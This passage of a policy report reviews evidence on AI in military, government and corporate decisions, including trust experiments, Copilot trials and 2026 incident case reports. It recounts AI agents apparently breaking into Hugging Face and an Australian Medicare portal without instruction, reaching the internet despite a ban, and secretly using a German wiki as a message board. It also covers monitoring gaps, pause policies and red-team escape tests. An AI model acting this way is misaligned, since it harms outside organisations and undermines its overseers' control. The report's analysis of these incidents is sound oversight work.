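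Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the public, and guessing would have given about 50%. People who can see the answer for themselves have less reason to follow bad advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this advantage, but five images measure skill only roughly.

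The paper also reports rates of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice from a machine, of 44% for cadets and 45% for the public. These rates are probably far too high. The paper says it counted cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but its totals of 516 for cadets and 1,592 for the public are close to the expected number of all easy rounds with AI advice, about 524 and 1,560. The totals therefore seem to include people who were already right, saw the AI agree and kept their answer.

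Algorithm aversion can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found strong algorithm aversion in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants used a replica of an AI system that helps select targets, and were especially reluctant to rely on it when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced this reluctance and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. However, explanations would do harm if they led people to accept bad recommendations.

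Schneier (2026) drew attention to the study in *AI for Military Support*, and a reader objected that Israeli operators in Gaza had reportedly approved some AI-suggested targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds are probably incorrect, and they attribute how the system was used to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. If so, an experiment on individual operators would miss the most important decision, which their superiors had already made.

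*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey experiment on trust in AI among senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology. Details such as the technology's precision and the number of civilian deaths were varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest, but it did not depend on whether rivals such as China had the technology.

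Lushenko presents this as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers read descriptions of technology used in a war, for purposes such as strikes and intelligence collection, rather than to advise leaders on whether to fight one. The officers also only rated their trust. Someone who reports little trust in an autonomous system may still follow it when anxious and short of sleep, and Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not recreate those conditions of a real crisis. The Australian Army Research Centre describes research that instead put people in realistic simulations and recorded their decisions about lethal force. The findings suggest that people may sometimes disregard an AI tool's data altogether.

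### Advice to leaders in a crisis

None of these experiments gave a cabinet or a national security council an AI adviser and measured whether it handled a crisis better. The closest evidence concerns soldiers identifying or striking targets, and it may not apply to institutional decisions. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. A president judging whether a blockade will make the other side back down cannot check an AI's advice against a picture, as a cadet identifying an aircraft can.

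Planning also requires skills that these tasks do not test. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports that language models were unreliable at calculation, geography and long-term memory in work with US Army staff officers. Newer models may no longer have some of these faults, but a staff would need to check before relying on one to plan troop movements.

Studying each recommendation alone can also miss the effects of speed. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) covers how these systems expand the scale and pace of attacks, as well as how people respond to them. Suppose a headquarters approves 20 targets a day and 10% are mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 100, mistakes rise from two a day to five, even though each decision is better on average.

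A more direct test would put teams of officials through the same simulated crisis and randomly give half the teams an AI adviser. A crisis has no agreed right answer, but researchers could plant evidence that an attack was an accident and record whether each team noticed it. They could also have the AI make one clearly bad recommendation and see whether anyone challenged it. Such a trial would need many busy people, because each team produces only one result. With 200 officials in teams of five, each group would have 20 teams, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. Like the planned trial with officials in Sri Lanka, it could easily miss a benefit of typical size.

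## AI use observed in governments and companies

Few institutions wait for trials before they adopt AI. Officials and managers already use it at work, and governments and consultancies have begun to measure how much. They mostly count tools and survey people about whether they like the tools and how much time they think the tools save, so the results provide very little evidence about whether decisions have improved.

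### What the US government counts

US federal agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the growth. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the uses, while 11 small agencies listed 60 between them. Nearly 60% of the projects with a reported stage were still pilots or had not reached deployment.

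The "high-impact" label, which agencies gave to 445 uses (about 12%), is a better guide to how many decisions AI affects than the total number of uses. The total counts a transcription tool in one office and a system that processes benefit claims for millions of people as one use each. Under the Trump administration's rules, the label applies when AI output is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The Biden administration's rules had also covered AI that "significantly influence[d]" outcomes.

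The change matters for decision-support tools, because people still make the final decision. If an AI system ranks threat reports and an agent chooses which ones to pursue, the ranking may well determine what the agent reads, but the agency can argue that the ranking isn't the principal basis for the choice. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their high-risk status between the two inventories, including systems that sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

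Agencies are supposed to describe in their AI inventories how they tested and monitor high-impact systems, and how people can appeal. Over 85% of the entries for deployed high-impact systems lacked some of this information. Agencies may have tested systems without reporting it, but outsiders cannot tell. The inventories also omit uses that agencies cannot disclose and any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting body.

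### Ministers and their chatbots

Inventories also miss ministers' own use of chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot rough ideas, asks for a structure and a few more ideas, and repeats this four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts he had written in his official capacity, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister. Marsh finds it hard to see how the use Wildberger described could fall outside his job as minister. The ministry may have meant only use through official accounts, in which case its answer leaves out the use most likely to affect policy.

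Other evidence is just as partial. Chancellor Merz has said he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by its suggestions, which included specific wording. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. They were fairly simple. In one he asked which podcasts he should appear on, and in another why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected broader information requests as "vexatious", so nobody outside it knows what most officials ask AI tools.

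The way officials phrase a request can change a chatbot's answer. AlgorithmWatch gave a model two invented emails requesting answers for different German politicians' offices, and it reached opposite conclusions about the evidence, even though both emails asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty. Some official guidance advises staff to tell the chatbot which minister a briefing is for. Marsh supports trying several prompts for each question, which would at least show an official when the answer depends on the audience.

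British officials have also changed tools faster than anyone could evaluate them. Redbox was handling about 30,000 messages a week months before the government began winding it down. The Cabinet Office has been moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 staff. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) quotes a senior official, under the pseudonym David Black, who says that many civil servants simply use ChatGPT on their own phones.

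### Twenty-six minutes a day

The best-known British evidence comes from a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The trial, described in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations in the last three months of 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister called this "a strong impact on time savings".

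The 26-minute average comes from a survey of users near the end of the trial. Respondents chose a range for the time they saved each day, from under five minutes to over an hour, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. Of the 20,000 licence holders, 7,115 answered, and they seem to have been keener on Copilot than those who did not. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas around 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If those who did not answer saved no time, the average falls to about nine minutes a day (26 × 7,115 / 20,000).

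People also misjudge how much time they save. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. A survey would therefore have recorded a speed-up instead of a slowdown, though newer tools may well have made them faster since. The adjudicators in Colorado also liked a tool that saved them almost no time.

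Two of the 12 organisations published their own evaluations. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff at the Department for Business and Trade kept diaries of their tasks and estimated how long each would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted time as lost if nobody used the output, or if the person did the task only because they had Copilot.

| Task | Average hours saved, unadjusted | After both adjustments |
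|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustments make sense for measuring time, but they count every extra task as lost time. An official who uses Copilot to run an analysis that nobody previously had time for would lower the department's score, even if the analysis prevented a bad decision.

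The department also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do the same kinds of task. Those with Copilot summarised reports better and faster, taking under 13 minutes compared with almost 42 for those without it. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, and they made slides faster but worse. With so few people, differences in skill could explain these results, although the Central Bank of Ireland's larger trial also found that AI improved work on documents but worsened work with data.

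The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement. This is weak evidence against a gain, because measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, which collected little data on it. The department assigned about 30% of its licences at random, so it could have compared those people's work with that of similar colleagues who were not selected, but it did not.

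The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it, adjusting for their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, and users rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. But licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, nobody measured their work beforehand, and every outcome was self-reported.

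The meaning of the 19-minute figure is also unclear. The evaluation reports savings of 26 minutes for searching and 25 for emails, so 19 minutes can be the daily total only if other tasks took longer with AI. If it is the average for each of the eight tasks, the total would be an implausible two and a half hours a day.

None of these evaluations looked at whether ministers or managers made better decisions. Policy and legal staff, who draft the options ministers choose from, reported some of the weakest benefits. The Government Digital Service found that policy teams had trouble with nuance and conflicting sources. Legal and policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot useful for simple tasks but less suitable for their main work.

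AI use across the wider civil service looks modest. In the autumn 2025 staff survey, 27% said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* (2026). The Copilot trial's average saving of 26 minutes a day would be over two hours a week. The two results are compatible because the survey includes many people without Copilot, but the trial average cannot be applied to all staff. For FDA (2026), a civil service trade union surveyed 2,000 managers. Nearly two thirds had used AI, Bowie reports, but nine in ten of those described using it only for basic administration, such as managing meetings.

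The Department for Work and Pensions uses a specialised AI tool called Whitemail to scan thousands of incoming letters for signs that the writer may be at risk of harm. Whitemail affects whom the department helps first, and its value depends on what share of the people at risk it finds. Probation officers used another specialised tool, Justice Transcribe, to summarise over 150,000 meetings in five months, which saved about ten minutes per meeting. In 2026, the head of the National Audit Office was still asking who was making sure that Copilot licences delivered the expected gains (Government Transformation, *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*, 2026).

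### Output and profit in companies

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on earnings was unchanged at 37%. Firms may need longer to benefit, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, or many agents may do little of value. The survey relies on managers' own reports and cannot separate these explanations.

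*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced agents became only a little faster and their quality fell slightly. A manager who looked only at issues per hour would have seen an improvement in both groups and missed the drop in quality.

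Time saved has the same weakness, because one way to save time is to check less. In an invented example, AI cuts the time an official spends on a safety report from ten hours to two, but raises the chance of missing a serious flaw from 1% to 2%. At £50 an hour, the department saves £400. If a missed flaw costs £1 million, the expected loss rises by £10,000, but a survey about time would record only the eight hours saved. Conversely, an official who spends those eight hours questioning the report's authors saves no time but may make a much better decision.

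The quality of an institution's decisions is easier to judge from its records of them than from its profits. A reckless product launch can be profitable for years, earnings also depend on demand, prices and luck, and a regulator has no earnings. An institution could take a random sample of decisions made with and without AI, remove any sign of which is which, and have experienced reviewers mark the evidence and the options considered. If it also chose at random which decisions were made with AI, the difference in marks would measure the effect of the tool. Counting successful appeals is easier, but it misses people who were wronged and never appealed.

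### False AI output in public decisions

In autumn 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It acted on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly told MPs that the force had not used AI. He later admitted in a letter that the claim about the West Ham match came from Copilot, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

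The false match was one of several problems. After an inspection by Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, the home secretary told the Commons that the police had overstated the threat from Maccabi's supporters and understated the threat to them (Westminster Brief, *West Midlands Police*). The inspection also found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. MPs later found that Copilot had produced more of the inaccurate evidence than was first known (Harris, 2026, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*). They also concluded that local councillors had a "disproportionate opportunity to exert influence" (quoted in The Independent, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs*).

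The group might therefore have banned the supporters without AI. Copilot probably gave people who already favoured a ban another reason for it, which they had little motive to check. Guildford lost his job, and the police watchdog wrote to MPs in August 2026 about its investigation of him and other members of the force (IOPC's *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct* (2026)).

The other well-documented case involved a contractor's review. In 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000 with a government department, the consultancy Deloitte reviewed Australia's automated system for penalising jobseekers. After the review was published, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used an OpenAI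 model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the errors did not affect the recommendations. That may be right if the recommendations rested on Deloitte's examination of the system, but the department had accepted and published the review without noticing the errors.

In both cases, outsiders could disprove the claim by looking up a fixture or a reference. A summary that omits the strongest objection to a policy contains no false statement to check, so an official may never learn that it was misleading. Known cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often AI misleads public bodies, and they probably overrepresent crude fabrications. The formula behind the 2025 US tariffs resembled chatbots' answers, but it should not be counted as a known case because nobody has established where officials got it.

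### The adoption gap

Such errors are a risk of using AI, but Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that it is also dangerous for governments to wait. The gap is government's lag behind the private sector in using AI. The paper notes that AI-related posts made up four times as large a share of job listings in the private sector as in the public sector, and that public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans.

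Its explanation is that governments have too few technical staff, old computer systems, slow procurement and strict legal duties. Officials also gain little when a new tool works and take the blame when it fails. Bowie gives a British example of these problems combining. An AI pilot performed well until the department tried to put it into live use, which meant changing several connected systems. Nobody could say what the changes would break or who was responsible for the risk.

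Forethought expects the gap between companies and governments to widen, partly because companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience that help them use it better. A government whose delay in adopting AI stays constant can also fall further behind as progress speeds up, because a 12-month review, for example, will be more out of date by the time it ends.

A government that is far behind in adopting AI may rush to catch up after a crisis or a public failure. It would have less time to test systems, fewer staff who understand them and probably fewer suppliers to bargain with, and the systems would be more powerful. Gradual adoption lets an agency make its mistakes on weaker systems. Forethought therefore favours steady adoption now, with emergency teams of experts in case that doesn't happen.

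Adopting AI quickly also has risks. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could use them to steer its decisions or access sensitive data. Automated military systems might escalate a conflict, and rival states might automate faster in response. Forethought therefore prefers measures that make adoption both quicker and safer, such as hiring technical staff, who can buy better tools and test them. It rejects a general policy of speeding up or slowing down.

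The figures from 2026 support Forethought's account of the causes better than its prediction of a widening gap. Brookings found the same shortages of skills and money and the same caution. Since the start of 2025, the federal government had advertised 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, compared with 318 AI-related listings in 2024 alone. Agencies also begin budgeting a year and a half before the financial year, so they must guess what AI will be able to do by then.

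It is much harder to tell whether the gap between governments and companies is growing. The number of federal AI uses rose by 69% in a year, and the share of very large firms scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, but a count of projects can't be compared directly with a share of firms. In Britain, the National Audit Office found in 2024 that AI was not yet widely used in government. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* (2026) reports a survey in which all 30 departments were using it, but does not identify who ran the survey. Governments have probably almost caught up with companies in using at least some AI.

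Governments may still be behind on using AI for important work, but so are many companies. In late 2024, 78% of organisations in a McKinsey survey used AI in at least one part of their business, but only 16% used it in five or more. To measure the gap between governments and companies properly, someone would have to ask officials and company staff doing similar work the same questions every year.

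Officials may still use AI when their institution is slow to adopt it. If they use chatbots on their own phones, the institution is exposed to the errors but has no records of the use, provides no training and can't learn from its mistakes. Pushing staff to adopt AI quickly can also be counterproductive. Brookings suggests that the Trump administration may have made federal staff more hesitant by linking AI to DOGE's job cuts, since people have little reason to help introduce a tool they expect to replace them.

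## Case reports: decisions by AI developers and governments in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers and governments left records of individual decisions, mostly because something had gone wrong and outsiders wanted an explanation. Such records can reveal more about how institutions decide than surveys of the time AI saves.

Such cases can show where a warning stalled and how long each step took, but not how well companies and governments usually decide. The cases below are well known because they were dramatic or involved powerful people, while a company that stopped a dangerous test in time may have left no public trace. Nobody can test what a different decision would have changed, and the parties themselves wrote much of the evidence. For example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but only for 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI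 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This left out what OpenAI's staff had known and decided in the six weeks before.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. The table draws on the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, OpenAI's other posts, and press coverage. Astra is the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

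| Date | What OpenAI knew | What it chose | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert had come from agents in a hacking test | Let the test continue | By 26 August |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed tests | By 26 August |
| 20 July | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and stopped the tests | 21 July |
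| 7 August | Astra might have critical hacking ability | Slowed Astra's development | 7 August |
| July–August | Its internal safeguards were too weak for its newest models | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run | 18 August |
| 28 August | Stricter security requirements were in place | Restarted the largest run | 1 September |
| 1–3 September | Astra did have critical hacking ability | Began releasing it, with limits on hacking uses | 1 September |
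| 20 September | An agent in training had reached the internet despite a ban | Stopped the run, then paused all training of its most capable models | By 27 September |
| 1 October | Tests had found more flaws, which it had fixed | Resumed training | 23 October |

The decision of 27 June looks worst, even without hindsight. Staff had traced the alert to agents using an internal service in ways nobody intended, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. Suppose stopping it for a week would have cost $200,000 and a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. Stopping would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. These figures are invented, but the agents were good at hacking and had already misused one system, so it seems likely that stopping the test would have lowered the chance by more than that.

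The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July also lacked information that colleagues had. In late May, another team had seen an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They therefore treated the incident as a set of security flaws to repair, and the tests resumed two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

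OpenAI disclosed its involvement quickly once it knew that it was responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most serious alerts. In June, a test continued unless someone thought it had to stop. Under the rules announced in August, these alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

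### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face attack and the finding that Astra might have critical hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at that level.

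A pre-set trigger may have worked here, but OpenAI did not say in its posts when the two-week pause began, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trigger caused it or OpenAI had already paused because of the attack. The trigger had a clearer effect on Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed a conclusion it had reached only the night before (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also slowed Astra's development, as the policy required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

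The decision to release Astra rested mostly on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a simulation based on the July attack, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving harmful hacking help, compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI added further safeguards to catch some of the remaining 8.5% and gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

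These are large improvements, but a result of zero does not show that a model never misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%, which would matter for a model that carries out millions of tasks. OpenAI also decided how much risk was acceptable, ran the tests and stood to profit from the release. It may have judged correctly, but it had a strong incentive to find the safeguards sufficient.

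On 20 September, an agent in a different training run reached the internet. OpenAI's safety case had assumed this was impossible, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the assumption was wrong. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the August rule applied to this alert, they took five times as long as it allowed.

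OpenAI's wider response was much stronger than in June. It halted all training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any work in which the models used tools, and abandoned the training of the model involved. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents found several ways out, which it closed before resuming. The agents probably helped the company notice problems that its staff had missed.

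The public learned about the pause within a week, but OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

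According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is stronger evidence of caution than a short pause, since delaying a release costs sales. But the account comes from the press and doesn't cover which other options OpenAI considered.

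OpenAI was slower to disclose incidents that did not look like ordinary security breaches. Its agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stayed quiet about this for weeks. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's explanation was that the activity resembled misbehaviour it had already documented, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour during training. The lack of a standard explains why staff were unsure what to do, but they could still have told the wiki's owner.

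### The Australian Medicare portal

The best-documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November after a senator requested them, so the evidence doesn't depend only on what OpenAI chose to publish. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

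Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public files. It was still 18 June in the United States, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, used that date. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The warning then took three months to reach the prime minister's office:

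- **54 days** passed before OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, on or before 12 August.
- **29 more days** passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. It used an address for security tip-offs from the public.
- **About 36 hours** passed before the agency's staff noticed the email.
- **Nine days** after the email arrived, the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute finally heard about the incident.

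The first delay occurred because OpenAI did not notice the break-in until it reviewed billions of past agent runs. Its monitoring at the time did not cover all the runs in which models used tools, and wider monitoring might have caught the incident in June.

The second delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI by then had the information. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that staff had treated the incident as a technical problem and wanted to speak to their technical counterparts. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* reports that he apologised and called this response inadequate. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), which covers the same hearing, quotes the admission that the company's initial responses "fell short".

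OpenAI's 29-day wait left the portal exposed. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw after about ten hours, compared with two and a half years before AI. OpenAI waited about 70 times longer than those ten hours. The comparison is rough because few people knew about this flaw, but OpenAI could not be sure that nobody else would find it. An obvious alternative was to send a short warning at once and the details later.

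Services Australia handled the technical side reasonably well once it had read the email. Its staff confirmed the flaw within a few days and strengthened the portal's security while they investigated. The failure was in communication. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Telling Marles at that meeting would have alerted the top of government faster than the route OpenAI chose. Altman deserves more blame if he knew about the incident by then, but either way the company had no reliable way of getting such news to a government.

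Albanese described the breach as minor, which is a fair judgement of the outcome but does not make the delay a good decision. For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know that its agent had entered the portal, let alone whether it had taken anything sensitive.

Both sides have since changed their procedures. Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident, and that it told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another break-in. One quick notice is encouraging, although it came in the week before he appeared before the inquiry. In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory safety standards, a new regulator and deadlines for reporting incidents.

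The new rules still need legislation, planned for 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. Such a duty would help with the 29-day delay but not the 54-day one, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The independent audits that the parliamentary committee proposed, described in UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, might help with the longer delay.

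### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

OpenAI paused under a policy that required it to. Anthropic had made a similar promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards, but dropped it in a policy revision that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

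The argument for this condition is that if a company stops alone, a rival that cares less about safety may take the lead, and the world would then get the same dangerous technology at almost the same time. The newsletter Transformer took a bleaker view in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

A promise to pause only with a clear lead is a problem when the race is close. Suppose three companies are within a month of one another, and all three think their newest models are too dangerous to develop further. Under this promise none of them has to stop, whereas the older, unconditional promise would require all three to stop. The older promise works badly when only one company has made it, so the disagreement is partly about whether others would follow. A promise to pause if named competitors also pause would avoid both problems, but the companies would need a way to check on one another.

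Anthropic at least changed its rule openly instead of leaving it in place and ignoring it. But a pre-set trigger is meant to bind a company when stopping becomes expensive, and regulators should not rely on a commitment that the company can withdraw as that moment approaches.

In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests (B360, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack*). On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Kahn (2026) also reported the pause in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. Anthropic also searched hundreds of millions of interaction records for break-ins at Australian government sites, and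 told the inquiry in October that it had found none.

A company can therefore pause without a binding promise, but these pauses were a fairly easy test because neither company had to pause for long while competitors carried on. Each pause was partial and lasted only weeks, and OpenAI was holding back some of its own training during the same summer, so neither company lost much of its competitive position to the other. Both were also under pressure from a petition for a coordinated slowdown, signed by more than 1,000 people in the technology industry, and from US senator Bernie Sanders, who had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to stop.

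### The US government in September

The US government took a much softer approach in September than in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. By mid-September, President Trump had rejected calls for restrictions on AI, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with six technology companies about their internal safety controls.

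Trump could sign a voluntary accord without accepting binding rules, so these two weeks don't necessarily show a change of mind. In November he was still promising to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that people had to watch the technology carefully. His government's responses in June and September differed more sharply. In June it immediately restricted specific models on the basis of one report, but in late September, with several confirmed break-ins by AI agents to consider, it asked for voluntary measures. There may be good reasons for the difference, since an order against one company is easier to issue and lift than rules for a whole industry. But the government has not published the advice or the options that Trump considered, so outsiders can judge the result much better than the reasoning.

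The Trump administration was also negotiating with China. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations around 20 September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. After Trump met President Xi Jinping a few days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

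Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Before the trip, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

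An unwritten agreement is quicker to reach, and it may still make each side less afraid that the other will hand control of its weapons to machines. But it does not define what it means for a person to take part in a decision. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation after a few seconds takes part, though perhaps without exercising any real judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

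The warning channel needs similar detail. Both governments would have to agree on which incidents count as serious and how soon to report them, and each would need someone on duty with the authority to act. OpenAI's email to Services Australia took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, even though it passed through only one government, which had no reason to distrust the sender.

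## Institutional designs proposed for the transition

Institutions have to set up most of the designs proposed for the transition, like a warning channel between governments, before they need them. The designs differ in how long they take to set up and whether anyone can enforce them.

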